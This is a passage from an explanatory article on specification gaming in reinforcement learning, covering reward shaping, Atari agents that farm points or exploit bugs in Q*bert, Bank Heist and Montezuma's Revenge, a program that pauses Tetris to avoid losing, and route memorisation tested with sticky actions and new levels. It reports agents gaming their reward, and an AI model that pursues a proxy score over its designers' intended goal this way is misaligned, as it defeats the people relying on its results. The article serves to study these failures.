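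The boat's points do not fit the formula. After a lap of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the targets are standing again, so the game is effectively in the same state. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus over that lap would have to be Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, and with discounting it could differ from zero only slightly if the potential were small. But the boat gains the points for three targets on every lap. Counting the score as part of the state and using it as the potential would not solve the problem, because the potential has to return to zero when the game ends, so the final step would subtract every point the boat had earned.

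Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the game. Some other bonuses are still harmless. Target points would have been harmless on a course where targets never reappeared and all lay on the fastest line to the finish, but the designer would have had to check for those conditions. A potential-based bonus needs no such check because it is safe on any course.

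A recent experiment isolates the effect of the formula. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal. A strip of wall or lava with a single gap blocked the way, and the agents could see only a small area around themselves. Some agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle example. These agents could earn about 2 points, after discounting, by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. Reaching the goal earned at most 1 point, plus about 1 more in bonuses on a direct route.

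None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and in testing they went in loops in nearly every episode. Other agents received a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), calculated from the same distances. By the end of training, these agents reached the goal in 97% of episodes with the wall and 61% with the lava.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent in training may take a long time to find or may never find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering the agent away from the parts of the game it needs to explore. The agents that crossed the lava 61% of the time, compared with 76% without any bonus, illustrate this. Their potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, which doesn't account for where the gap is.

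The rule that final states have zero potential caused a stranger problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials, which started at −1 and rose towards zero near the goal. Falling into the lava also ends the game, so it raises the potential to zero too. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward.

Over a whole episode these bonuses cancel, as the theorem requires, so dying is never the best policy. Early in training, however, the agent had not yet learned this, and 53% of the episodes with the straight-line potential ended in the lava, compared with 22.5% without a bonus.

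A potential that measured the shortest path through the gap worked much better in the lava task, raising final success to 93%. But in the task with a wall, when the researchers narrowed the agent's view, 3 of 10 agents with this potential went in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 agents without a bonus learned it. The researchers suspected that the cause was a small reward the formula gives at every step when potentials are negative. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 new agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown. An agent can therefore go in circles even when its bonus satisfies the theorem, though the fault is then in the learning rather than the stated target.

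The theorem has a more basic limit that matters for the boat. It guarantees that adding a bonus to a task's reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but it doesn't protect a goal that the reward leaves out. OpenAI trained its agent on the game score, so there was no separate reward for finishing that a better bonus could have preserved. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction in general terms, saying that the guarantee applies when a bonus is added to the task reward, but not when another signal replaces it.

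Krakovna and colleagues' description of the targets as a shaping reward therefore fits the race the designers had in mind better than it fits the reward they used. If OpenAI had replaced the score with only a potential-based bonus, every policy would have earned the same return from a given start, whether the boat raced, circled or stayed at the dock. The agent would have had no reason to finish, even though the theorem still held.

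The theorem would help here only if someone first wrote a reward for finishing. A potential could then increase with how far along the course the boat was. The boat would gain a bonus for moving forward and lose it for turning back, and the best policy would still be to finish as fast as possible.

Even then, the theorem doesn't protect against bugs, because it takes the game's software as given, including any mistakes. If a hole in the scenery let the boat reach the finishing line in 20 steps, taking that shortcut would be the best policy without the bonus, and the theorem guarantees that it would remain the best policy with the bonus. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If sliding earns the most reward in the faulty simulator, no choice of potential will make walking the better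 policy. The designer has to fix the simulator or write a reward that excludes sliding.

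## Q*bert and other Atari games, where the agent farms points

The CoastRunners boat farmed points without exploiting a bug, because the targets in a lagoon kept reappearing. An experiment with the Atari game Q\*bert produced one exploit of that kind and another that depends on a bug.

In Q\*bert, the player hops diagonally around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the next stage begins once every cube has the target colour. The player starts with three lives and loses one by touching a purple enemy, as *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The intended goal is to clear one stage after another, but the stated objective is the score.

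Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Q\*bert and seven other Atari games to test whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised version that OpenAI had published in 2017. Overall it did, and in Q\*bert it also found two ways to collect points without clearing stages.

### An evolution strategy, step by step

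The network receives the last four screen pictures, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and rates each possible joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest rating. About 1.7 million adjustable numbers, the network's weights, determine these ratings, and training has to find good values for them:

1. The program starts with random weights.
2. It makes 798 copies of the network and adds a little random noise to the weights of each.
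3. Each copy plays one game, and the program records the final score.
4. The program ranks the copies by score and keeps the best 50.
5. It averages the weights of those 50, counting the better copies more heavily. By the published formula, the top copy makes up about 8% of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02%.
6. The average becomes the new network, and the program returns to step 2.

This procedure uses only the final score, not individual moves, so there is no discount factor, and a point at the end of a game counts as much as one at the beginning. The size of a lead doesn't matter either, so a copy that wins its round by a million points gets the same share of the average as one that wins by ten.

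Some researchers end a training game when the player first loses a life, which teaches agents to avoid dying. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue through all the lives to allow strategies that span several of them.

### Two ways to farm Q\*bert

In one such solution, the agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the stage. It waits until an enemy following it is right beside it, then jumps off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy jumps after it and dies. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so the agent can keep repeating the cycle.

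None of this requires a bug. The game awards points for a dead enemy and an extra life for enough points, so the agent can earn back the life it loses by jumping. Under the stated target, losing a life matters only if it reduces the points the agent can still earn. Agents in other games have learned to die on purpose for similar reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent in *First return, then explore* (2020) sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes Road Runner agents that die to replay a high-scoring stretch of the first level.

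In the other Q\*bert solution, the agent completes the first stage and then jumps from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the second stage, but the cubes start to flash and the score climbs quickly, getting close to a million by the time limit. The researchers did not know what caused this.

The experiments limited each game to 25,000 decisions of four frames each, which is about 28 minutes of play. Once the cubes are flashing, the final score depends largely on that limit.

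### An average of 263,242 points

The researchers trained three networks separately on Q\*bert, each for ten hours on 400 processors. They call this "five hours" because 800 processors would have taken about that long. They tested each network in 30 games that differed only in how long the agent had to wait at the start. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average.

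| Training time | Best network | Middle network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One hour" | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| "Five hours" | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

For comparison, random play scores about 164 and the usual human baseline is 13,455, according to *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021).

The researchers ranked the networks separately after one hour and five hours of training, so the best network at five hours was not necessarily the best at one. No network had scored above 8,000 after one hour, so the large scores came only with further training. Another network got worse, scoring 5,137 after five hours although none had scored below 5,850 after one.

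The best network exploited the bug in only eight of its 30 test games and got a low score in the other 22, so its average of 263,242 is far from its score in almost every game. If the low-scoring games brought about 3,000 points each and the other eight about 980,000, the average would be roughly 263,500 and the standard deviation 432,000, very close to the published figures.

A ranking by average score would still put this network far ahead of the one that scored about 16,673 every time. Someone who needed a dependable Q\*bert player would choose the consistent network, which also beat the human baseline.

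The training method probably contributed to the unreliability. Each copy played only one game per round, so a copy that happened to trigger the bug in that game would rank near the top, even if it would have failed in the next three. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the same weakness in Breakout, a game of knocking down a wall with a ball. Their best network learned to make a hole in one side of the wall and send the ball through it, which scores many points quickly, but it soon lost when the game started slightly differently.

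### Agents that stay in a poor loop

In 8 of 24 comparisons across the eight games, the networks did not improve significantly between one hour of training and five. In the submarine game Seaquest, most networks settled on diving to the bottom and firing left and right, which occasionally hit something. They never learned to deal with the falling oxygen supply, so they soon died. This strategy scores much better than random play, and the researchers believe that small changes to the weights rarely improve on it.

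Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that agents trained with a more conventional method got stuck in a similar way. They tested Rainbow, then a leading algorithm for Atari games, and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN. Both learn from experience during play to predict the future reward of each action, instead of comparing whole games.

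The researchers measured the agents against human world records. The usual baseline comes from a player with limited practice, and the typical world record is about 44 times as far above random play as that baseline is. On the new scale, an agent's result in a game is

(agent's score − random score) / (world record − random score)

so 0% means random play and 100% equals the record. After 200 million frames of training per game, Rainbow-IQN beat the record in 4 of 58 games. Its median result was 3.1%, which means that in half the games it had covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record.

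One reason Toromanoff and colleagues found for low scores was that, in some games, the agent quickly discovered a way to collect a small reward continuously and spent all of training on it. In Bank Heist, where the player drives from town to town robbing banks, bonuses come back when the player changes level. The agent took the same bonus again and again until the game timed out, and never reached a good score. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

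Their time limit did little to discourage this. Human records can take several hours of play, so they removed the usual limit of 5 or 30 minutes and stopped a game only after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours. The five-minute rule stops an agent that earns nothing, but not one that collects a small reward every few seconds by repeating a loop. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objected to unlimited games for this reason, citing agents that circle endlessly in Kangaroo, and recommended a 30-minute limit.

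It is unclear how often agents fall into these loops. Training on one game took almost a week on one graphics processor, so the researchers ran most games only once. They repeated training five times for 14 games, but did not report how many runs ended in a loop.

### Why clipping makes small rewards attractive

Atari scores vary widely in scale. A game of Pong ends between −21 and 21, while a score in Chopper Command can reach 999,900. To train on all the games with the same settings, researchers commonly clip the rewards, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1. Since the games award whole points, every gain counts as 1, whether it is 10 points or 1,000.

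The effect on a loop follows from the boat-race calculation. Suppose that a bonus in an Atari game gives 10 points every 50 steps, that completing the level takes 300 steps and gives 1,000 points, and that the discount factor is again 0.99:

| | Collecting the bonus for ever | Completing the level |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 15.3 | 49 |
| Clipped rewards | 1.53 | 0.049 |

With the original points, the agent scores more by completing the level than by repeating the loop. After clipping, the loop gives about 31 times as much reward as completing the level. Even if the level bonus were raised to a million points, the agent would still receive 1.

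This example leaves out the rewards on the next level, which may well be worth more than the loop. But an agent has to reach that level often enough to learn what it is worth, and clipping removes the large bonus that might have led it there. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect something similar happened in Kangaroo, where the agent easily earned rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second.

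Their clearest example of clipping is Bowling. A run of ten strikes brings a single large reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Knocking the pins down one at a time brings many separate rewards of 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. It bowled badly because it pursued the clipped reward, which had replaced the game's own score as the proxy for good play.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the original points instead of clipped rewards, and their agents still farmed Q\*bert. They also noticed that large rewards could draw an agent away from a game's main objective. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then waited where new enemies appear to collect the points for killing them, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ended. Using the original points shifts the incentive from farming frequent rewards, which clipping favours, to farming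 large ones.

Longer training therefore does not have one predictable result. In Q\*bert it took one network from 8,000 points or fewer to almost a million in its best games, while in Bank Heist the agent stayed in a poor loop it had found early on. Training time alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different algorithms and rewards. The evolution strategy may have used up to a billion frames by its "one hour" test, five times as many as Rainbow-IQN had to train on each game. Some of the looping agents might have escaped with more practice, though an agent that already earns a steady reward has little incentive to explore.

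### A program that paused Tetris

Such exploits do not require a neural network or any training in the usual sense. Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games by searching through possible futures. The program is real, although Murphy presented it at a joke conference on 1 April.

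The program works out its target from a short recording of Murphy playing. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, which hold facts such as the score, the number of lives and Mario's position. The program looks for bytes that tend to rise during the recording, assuming that winning means making numbers go up. It also combines bytes in order of importance, as a date combines year and month, so that moving from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2 counts as a rise. The resulting target resembles a game score and often includes the actual score, but it also includes counters that have nothing to do with playing well.

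To choose its next move, the program keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) long. It tries possible ten-frame moves in an emulator, plays out the candidate sequences after each, and measures how far the chosen bytes rise. It then commits to the most promising move, replaces the worst candidates and repeats the process. Because the emulator always responds the same way to the same button presses, the program can reproduce a good result once it has found one.

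The program played terribly in Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks together to complete rows. Placing a block immediately earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked blocks quickly and never completed a row. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way.

The program probably paused because every other future it examined led to the end of the game. A paused game can't be lost, and Murphy suggests that a pause may also count as modest progress, because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising. The program could press Start, which pauses the game, because it builds its moves from pieces of the recording, and Murphy had pressed Start to begin the game. He disliked the idea of just banning the button.

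Pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble, a game about two dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it tried new random sequences of future inputs. It eventually found a good one, resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession, whereas in Tetris it never found one that made resuming worthwhile.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can avoid losing in much the same way. Toromanoff and colleagues note that random play in Tennis and Pitfall brings far more negative than positive rewards, so agents learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means not serving.

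Murphy's program also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros. The game treats any contact with an enemy while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him, and the program used this to bounce up to a platform Mario would otherwise have missed. Early versions got stuck in the second level, where they jumped onto a ledge with four coins and kept jumping against a wall until time ran out. To continue, Mario had to turn round and go down past enemies. Murphy spent about six weekends on this one spot and added a procedure that lets the program go back and try again.

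### Where Atari scores stand

Scores have risen a great deal since these experiments. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. According to Fan, its training used the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play, and at least 35 human world records still stood in the results his review compared. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) then beat 24 of the 57 records with a hundredth as much play as Agent57. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reported that a learning rule discovered by a computer outperformed the rules people had designed for Atari.

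How close agents come to the best human play depends on how their scores are averaged. Agent57 averages 126% of the world records, but a few games with very high scores account for much of that. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore cap each game at 200%. With that cap, the 2023 agent averages 76.67%, and no agent had passed 80% by August 2025, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers still use the games, and in October 2026 *JAXtari* (2026) introduced a version of the test environment that is faster and easier to modify.

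Some of the published scores are wrong because of faults in the environment. When an agent reaches a million points in Asterix, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million and the score restarts from zero. An agent that played almost perfectly could therefore finish with any score below a million, and a weaker agent could appear to beat it.

A correct score can still be misleading. The best Q\*bert network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues would score about 1,980% on the usual scale, where the human baseline is 100%, but it earned nearly all its points on a stage it had already cleared, which the game never ended.

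## Montezuma's Revenge and Sonic, where a memorised route passes for skill

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, so nearly every game on it responds identically to identical play. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, too, each game began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always produced the same result. Anyone with one good list of inputs, however it was composed, could replay it for the same score every time, as software does with a tool-assisted speedrun.

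Researchers chose these games to test whether a program could learn to act well in many different situations, and they used the score as a proxy for that skill. In a deterministic game, one without chance, a program can score as well by replaying a memorised list of inputs as by responding to the situation.

### The Brute and sticky actions

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated the problem with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. Most of the time it follows the best sequence so far, but occasionally it tries a random move in case that leads to a higher score. It needs only one try to learn what a move leads to at a given point, because the game always responds the same way. The Brute identifies each situation by the history that led to it, so it never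 has to recognise an enemy or a ladder in the picture. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every frame, with a probability of 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new input and repeats the previous one. Suppose a list has 100 steps and each step presses a different button from the one before. The chance that the game carries out the whole list unchanged is

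0.75¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000003

or about one in three trillion. Real lists often hold a button down for many frames, and repeating a button that is already down changes nothing. But even if the 100 steps contain only ten changes of input, the list survives unchanged just 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% of the time.

An agent that watches the screen loses very little. A new input arrives on average a third of a frame late, which is about 6 milliseconds, and the agent can correct for any effect at its next decision. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the agent that made Atari games popular with researchers in 2015. Each program played 50 million frames per game:

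| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its points in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed.

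A deterministic test can even rank an agent that has memorised the game above one that plays better. Machado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone trained one set of agents without randomness and another with small disturbances. The agents trained with disturbances scored lower in the undisturbed game but held up better when disturbances were added.

Other researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait for a random time at the start. Enemies and hazards are then in slightly different places when play begins, so a single fixed list of moves no longer works reliably. But after the wait, the game is as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still do well. The Q\*bert experiment relied on a random wait, although Machado and colleagues name Q\*bert as a game in which a perfectly timed sequence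 can trigger a bug even then.

### One demonstration, learned backwards

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. To get the first key, the player must go down a ladder, cross to a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. An agent that moves at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps, so ordinary trial and error gives it almost nothing to learn from.

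Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got round this by starting the agent near the end of the game. They first recorded one playthrough of about 15 minutes, which scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They then trained the agent from a point near the end of the recording with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little. They repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

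If a reward depends on 20 correct choices in a row, each between two moves, random play needs about 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million, to find it. An agent that starts one move from the reward has only one choice to learn, and then one more each time the start moves back. The total work grows with the square of the number of choices, and 20² is only 400. Even so, training on Montezuma's Revenge took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and some runs failed, according to OpenAI's blog post about the same agent, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018).

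The finished agent scored 74,500, the highest published result at the time. It largely followed the recorded route but picked up more diamonds. It also exploited a key that reappeared nearly nine minutes into the game, using it to continue in a way the researchers had not shown it. In the notes to its published code, *atari-reset*, OpenAI attributed the key's return to a flaw in the emulator. Salimans and Chen later called it a feature of the game that they had not known about, and wrote only that enough time had passed for the key to return. They did not explain why they changed the description.

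The agent did more than replay a list of inputs. It chose its actions with a little randomness and at different intervals from the recording's, so it could never repeat the demonstration exactly and had to cope with slightly different positions. When Salimans and Chen made it wait for a random time at the start, most of its games still reached at least the demonstration's score. But its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 with sticky actions, and to 8,400 with a random action 1% of the time.

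Such disturbances also lower human scores, though Salimans and Chen had the impression that people lose less. The agent had probably learned to correct small errors close to the recorded route, but not to recover once several errors had carried it further away. A test that varied only the start would not have revealed this weakness.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, removed the need for a human recording. Their program, built at Uber's AI laboratory, first searches for a good route in the deterministic game:

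1. It shrinks every picture to 11 by 8 grey squares. Pictures that look the same at that size count as one place.
2. For each place it reaches, it saves the state of the emulator, the inputs that led there and the score.
3. It picks a saved place, preferring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited, and restores the emulator to that state.
4. From there it makes 100 random moves, usually repeating the previous one so that it gets somewhere.
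5. It saves any new places. If it has reached a known place with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, it replaces the old route.

This search resembles how people make tool-assisted speedruns, except that the program picks its moves at random. It uses no neural network and produces a list of inputs that works only if the game responds the same way every time.

In the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues turned such lists into a policy. They used Salimans and Chen's backward method, but with ten routes at once and with sticky actions and random waiting times throughout. Only 40% of attempts with a single route had succeeded, whereas all five attempts with ten routes did.

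The researchers also ran a version that received the character's position, the room, the level and where it had found its keys during the search. The network trained in the second phase took only the screen as input. The team published an improved program in *Nature* in 2021.

| Version | Average after the search, no randomness | Average after retraining, with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, without game knowledge | 57,439 | 43,763 |
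| 2019, with game knowledge | 148,220 | 666,474 |
| 2021, without game knowledge | 24,758 | 43,791 |

Factors other than randomness also affect the differences within these pairs. In the first row, the search had found a bug known as the "treasure room curse". The game normally moves the player on from the treasure room at the end of a level after a short time, but a particular sequence of moves lets the player stay for ever while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level, 51 got their highest score this way. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before retraining, so some of the drop to 43,763 probably comes from losing the bug's points.

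In the second row, the researchers cut every route off at the end of the third level, where it had earned between 35,200 and 51,900 points. The retrained agents finished 49.7 levels on average. Every level after the third has nearly the same layout, with small differences in timing, so skill from level 3 carries over. Without the usual time limit, the best run finished 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours of play and scored 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. The agents could handle changes in timing that would have made a fixed list of moves fail, but nobody had tested them on a new layout.

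In the 2021 version, retraining raised the score even without game knowledge. *First return, then explore* attributes such gains to finer improvements during retraining and to the use of demonstrations from ten separate searches, which let the agent follow the best of them. With game knowledge, the 2021 version averaged 1,731,645 points under sticky actions.

In Pitfall, a jungle game with few rewards, the 2019 search found routes worth about 70,000 points, but retraining failed on the full routes and produced a reliable policy only from shortened ones.

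### Was it fair to reset the game?

Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before the paper was ready, and said the algorithm had solved Montezuma's Revenge. Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post the same day. One complaint was that Uber had tested its agents only with random waiting times, while the rival results came from games with sticky actions. Retraining could fix that, and the scores in the 2019 paper include sticky actions.

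The more serious complaint was that, during training, Go-Explore could jump back to any saved moment, while the methods it had outscored had to play from the beginning every time. Irpan argued that researchers use games like this one to compare learning methods that will later be used on problems where rewinding is impossible. A program that beats the game by rewinding may therefore not have solved the problem that made the game interesting.

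Irpan also doubted that a route from a predictable game can always become a reliable policy. In the post's example, an archer chooses between a tiny target worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny target is better. If, for example, wind lets the archer hit the tiny target 20% of the time and the wide one 80% of the time, they are worth 20 and 40 points on average. A search without wind would return only shots at the tiny target, and practising them afterwards would not make them reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, giving the example of a program that learns to run across a busy motorway instead of using the footbridge because it has memorised exactly when each car will pass.

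Their defence is that many real projects train in a simulator anyway. A robotics team that wants a reliable robot has no reason to avoid a simulator's save function, as long as the final test includes the disturbances the robot will meet. The researchers suggested separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in the test and one with randomness in training too, much as speedrunners settle such arguments by opening a new category.

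The 2021 work partly answered Irpan. One version learned to walk back to promising places instead of restoring saved states, with randomness throughout training, and averaged 97,728 points. The best earlier method scored 11,618, though without the game knowledge that this version used. The version that restored saved states scored almost 18 times as much as the one that didn't, so restoring them mattered a great deal, but returning before exploring also worked without it.

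Irpan compared Go-Explore with an earlier program for Ms. Pac-Man, which saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them when it reached that level again. The program scored about a million points with replay and about 25,000 without it. Some of the most impressive Atari results also came before sticky actions were widely used, or did not use them. *First return, then explore* notes that DeepMind tested Agent57 under mostly deterministic conditions.

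### Sonic and levels the agent has never seen

Sticky actions vary the timing but leave the level unchanged. In 2018 OpenAI organised a contest that tested agents on new levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, Sega's series of fast platform games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark behind it, which uses 58 levels from three games, with 11 set aside for testing. The test levels contained mostly familiar objects and scenery in unfamiliar layouts.

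The reward depended on how far right Sonic got. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, and getting halfway earned 4,500. Finishing also earned a bonus, which fell from 1,000 points to zero over about five minutes. Moving left lost points, so an agent couldn't raise its score by running back and forth. But some levels require a long detour to the left, one of which takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. The reward used for training therefore counted only new progress to the right and did not penalise moving left.

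This reward specifies where Sonic should end up but not how he should get there. In a clip published with OpenAI's contest announcement, a PPO agent slips through the walls of a level and keeps moving right. The game also counted a level as complete once Sonic passed a certain horizontal position, so neither the reward nor the completion rule favoured going round the walls. OpenAI did not report how often this happened or whether it worked on other levels.

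Nichol and colleagues tested a program called JERK, for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", that ignores the screen. It runs right and jumps at random, backs up when it stops making progress, and replays its most successful sequences more and more often. It averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, while PPO without earlier practice averaged 1,489. The benchmark included a mild form of sticky actions, which delayed an input by one frame a quarter of the time. JERK allowed for this by keeping an average score for each sequence and replaying those with the best averages. A memorised list of inputs can still work despite small disturbances if the level leaves some room for error.

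Practice on the 47 training levels roughly doubled PPO's average score on the test levels, to 3,128. That score is averaged over a million steps of further practice on each test level, about 18 hours of play. By the end of that practice the agent had reached 3,926, still well below its 5,084 on the training levels. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour averaged 7,438.

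Part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the levels. But after about 50 million steps of training, the agent's scores kept rising on the training levels and stopped rising on the unseen ones, which suggests that it was memorising. Its scores on unseen levels also varied between zones. In Green Hill Zone it finished with 8,921 on the unseen level, close to the maximum. In Angel Island Zone it scored 9,668 on the training level and 4,375 on the unseen one.

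The contest drew submissions from 229 teams, and its organisers had to guard against memorisation by people as well as by programs. Contestants saw a score and a video after every submission, so they could tune their programs to the five levels behind the public leaderboard. OpenAI therefore judged the top ten on 11 new levels that experienced designers had made for the purpose. The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, and OpenAI's own PPO agent scored 4,070. The ranking changed only a little on the new levels, so the leading teams had not relied heavily on the five they knew.

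### How many levels general play requires

General play is skill that carries over to new levels, starting positions and small disturbances. To measure how much practice it takes, researchers need far more levels than any commercial game has. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. Its software can generate billions of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of different sizes, for the same number of steps each, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed:

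| Training levels | Simple network, seen levels | Simple network, unseen levels | Deeper network, seen levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both kinds of agent completed almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones. Among the simple networks, choosing the agent with the best training score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on new levels.

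The number of levels an agent needs depends on the network and the game. In CoinRun, the deeper network did well on new levels after training on about 4,000. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues also tested, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and reaching 98% took 64,000 mazes. The 47 Sonic levels were very few by this standard. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later extended the approach to 16 games with generated levels.

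In CoinRun, occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one during training also improved its results on new levels, about as much as a bonus for less predictable play did. Both helped more than the standard remedies for memorisation that Cobbe and colleagues tried, such as covering parts of the picture with blocks of colour. But Cobbe and colleagues also cite maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising the training levels. An agent that has memorised a maze can also learn to recover from a late button press.

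### Telling a fast route from skill

A memorised route is a fixed sequence of timed button presses, whereas a skilled player works out what to press from whatever is on the screen. On one fixed level, both can earn the same score, and the route may well be faster. Memorising a route is fine for a speedrunner who wants a record on that level. It becomes specification gaming when researchers wanted a capable player but rewarded only the score.

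Sticky actions reveal whether a route depends on exact timing, as they did with Salimans and Chen's agent. Only new levels can reveal whether an agent has memorised the layout. They also expose fixed lists of actions, since nobody could prepare a list for a level that did not exist during training. But new levels usually share the regularities of the old ones, so this test can still miss some failures. A CoinRun agent could complete thousands of unseen levels without anyone noticing that it was ignoring the coin, as long as the coin was always at the end.

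Agents have since become much better at unfamiliar levels. In a contest on Obstacle Tower, a climbing game with generated floors, the organisers' first agents climbed about three floors in towers they had not seen. The winning entry averaged nearly 20 floors, about as many as experienced human players, according to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*.

Current tests go further and use entirely different games. The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The organisers publish 25 of them and withhold 110, which they deliberately made unlike the public ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports scores close to the maximum on the public games, but cautions that some of the models were released after those games, so their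 training data may have included them.

The scoring also penalises finding a route by trying everything. According to *Schema* (2026), a completed level earns (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions on others.

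OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 withheld games that the organisers use to test commercial models, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, in this set-up, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. When only the notes it chose to keep were preserved, it scored 62.7%. Like the Atari games, these games are deterministic, so a stored list of inputs would complete any of them. Astra had never seen the games, so it had no such list and had to work out the rules as it played.

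## Hide-and-seek, and why longer training finds more exploits

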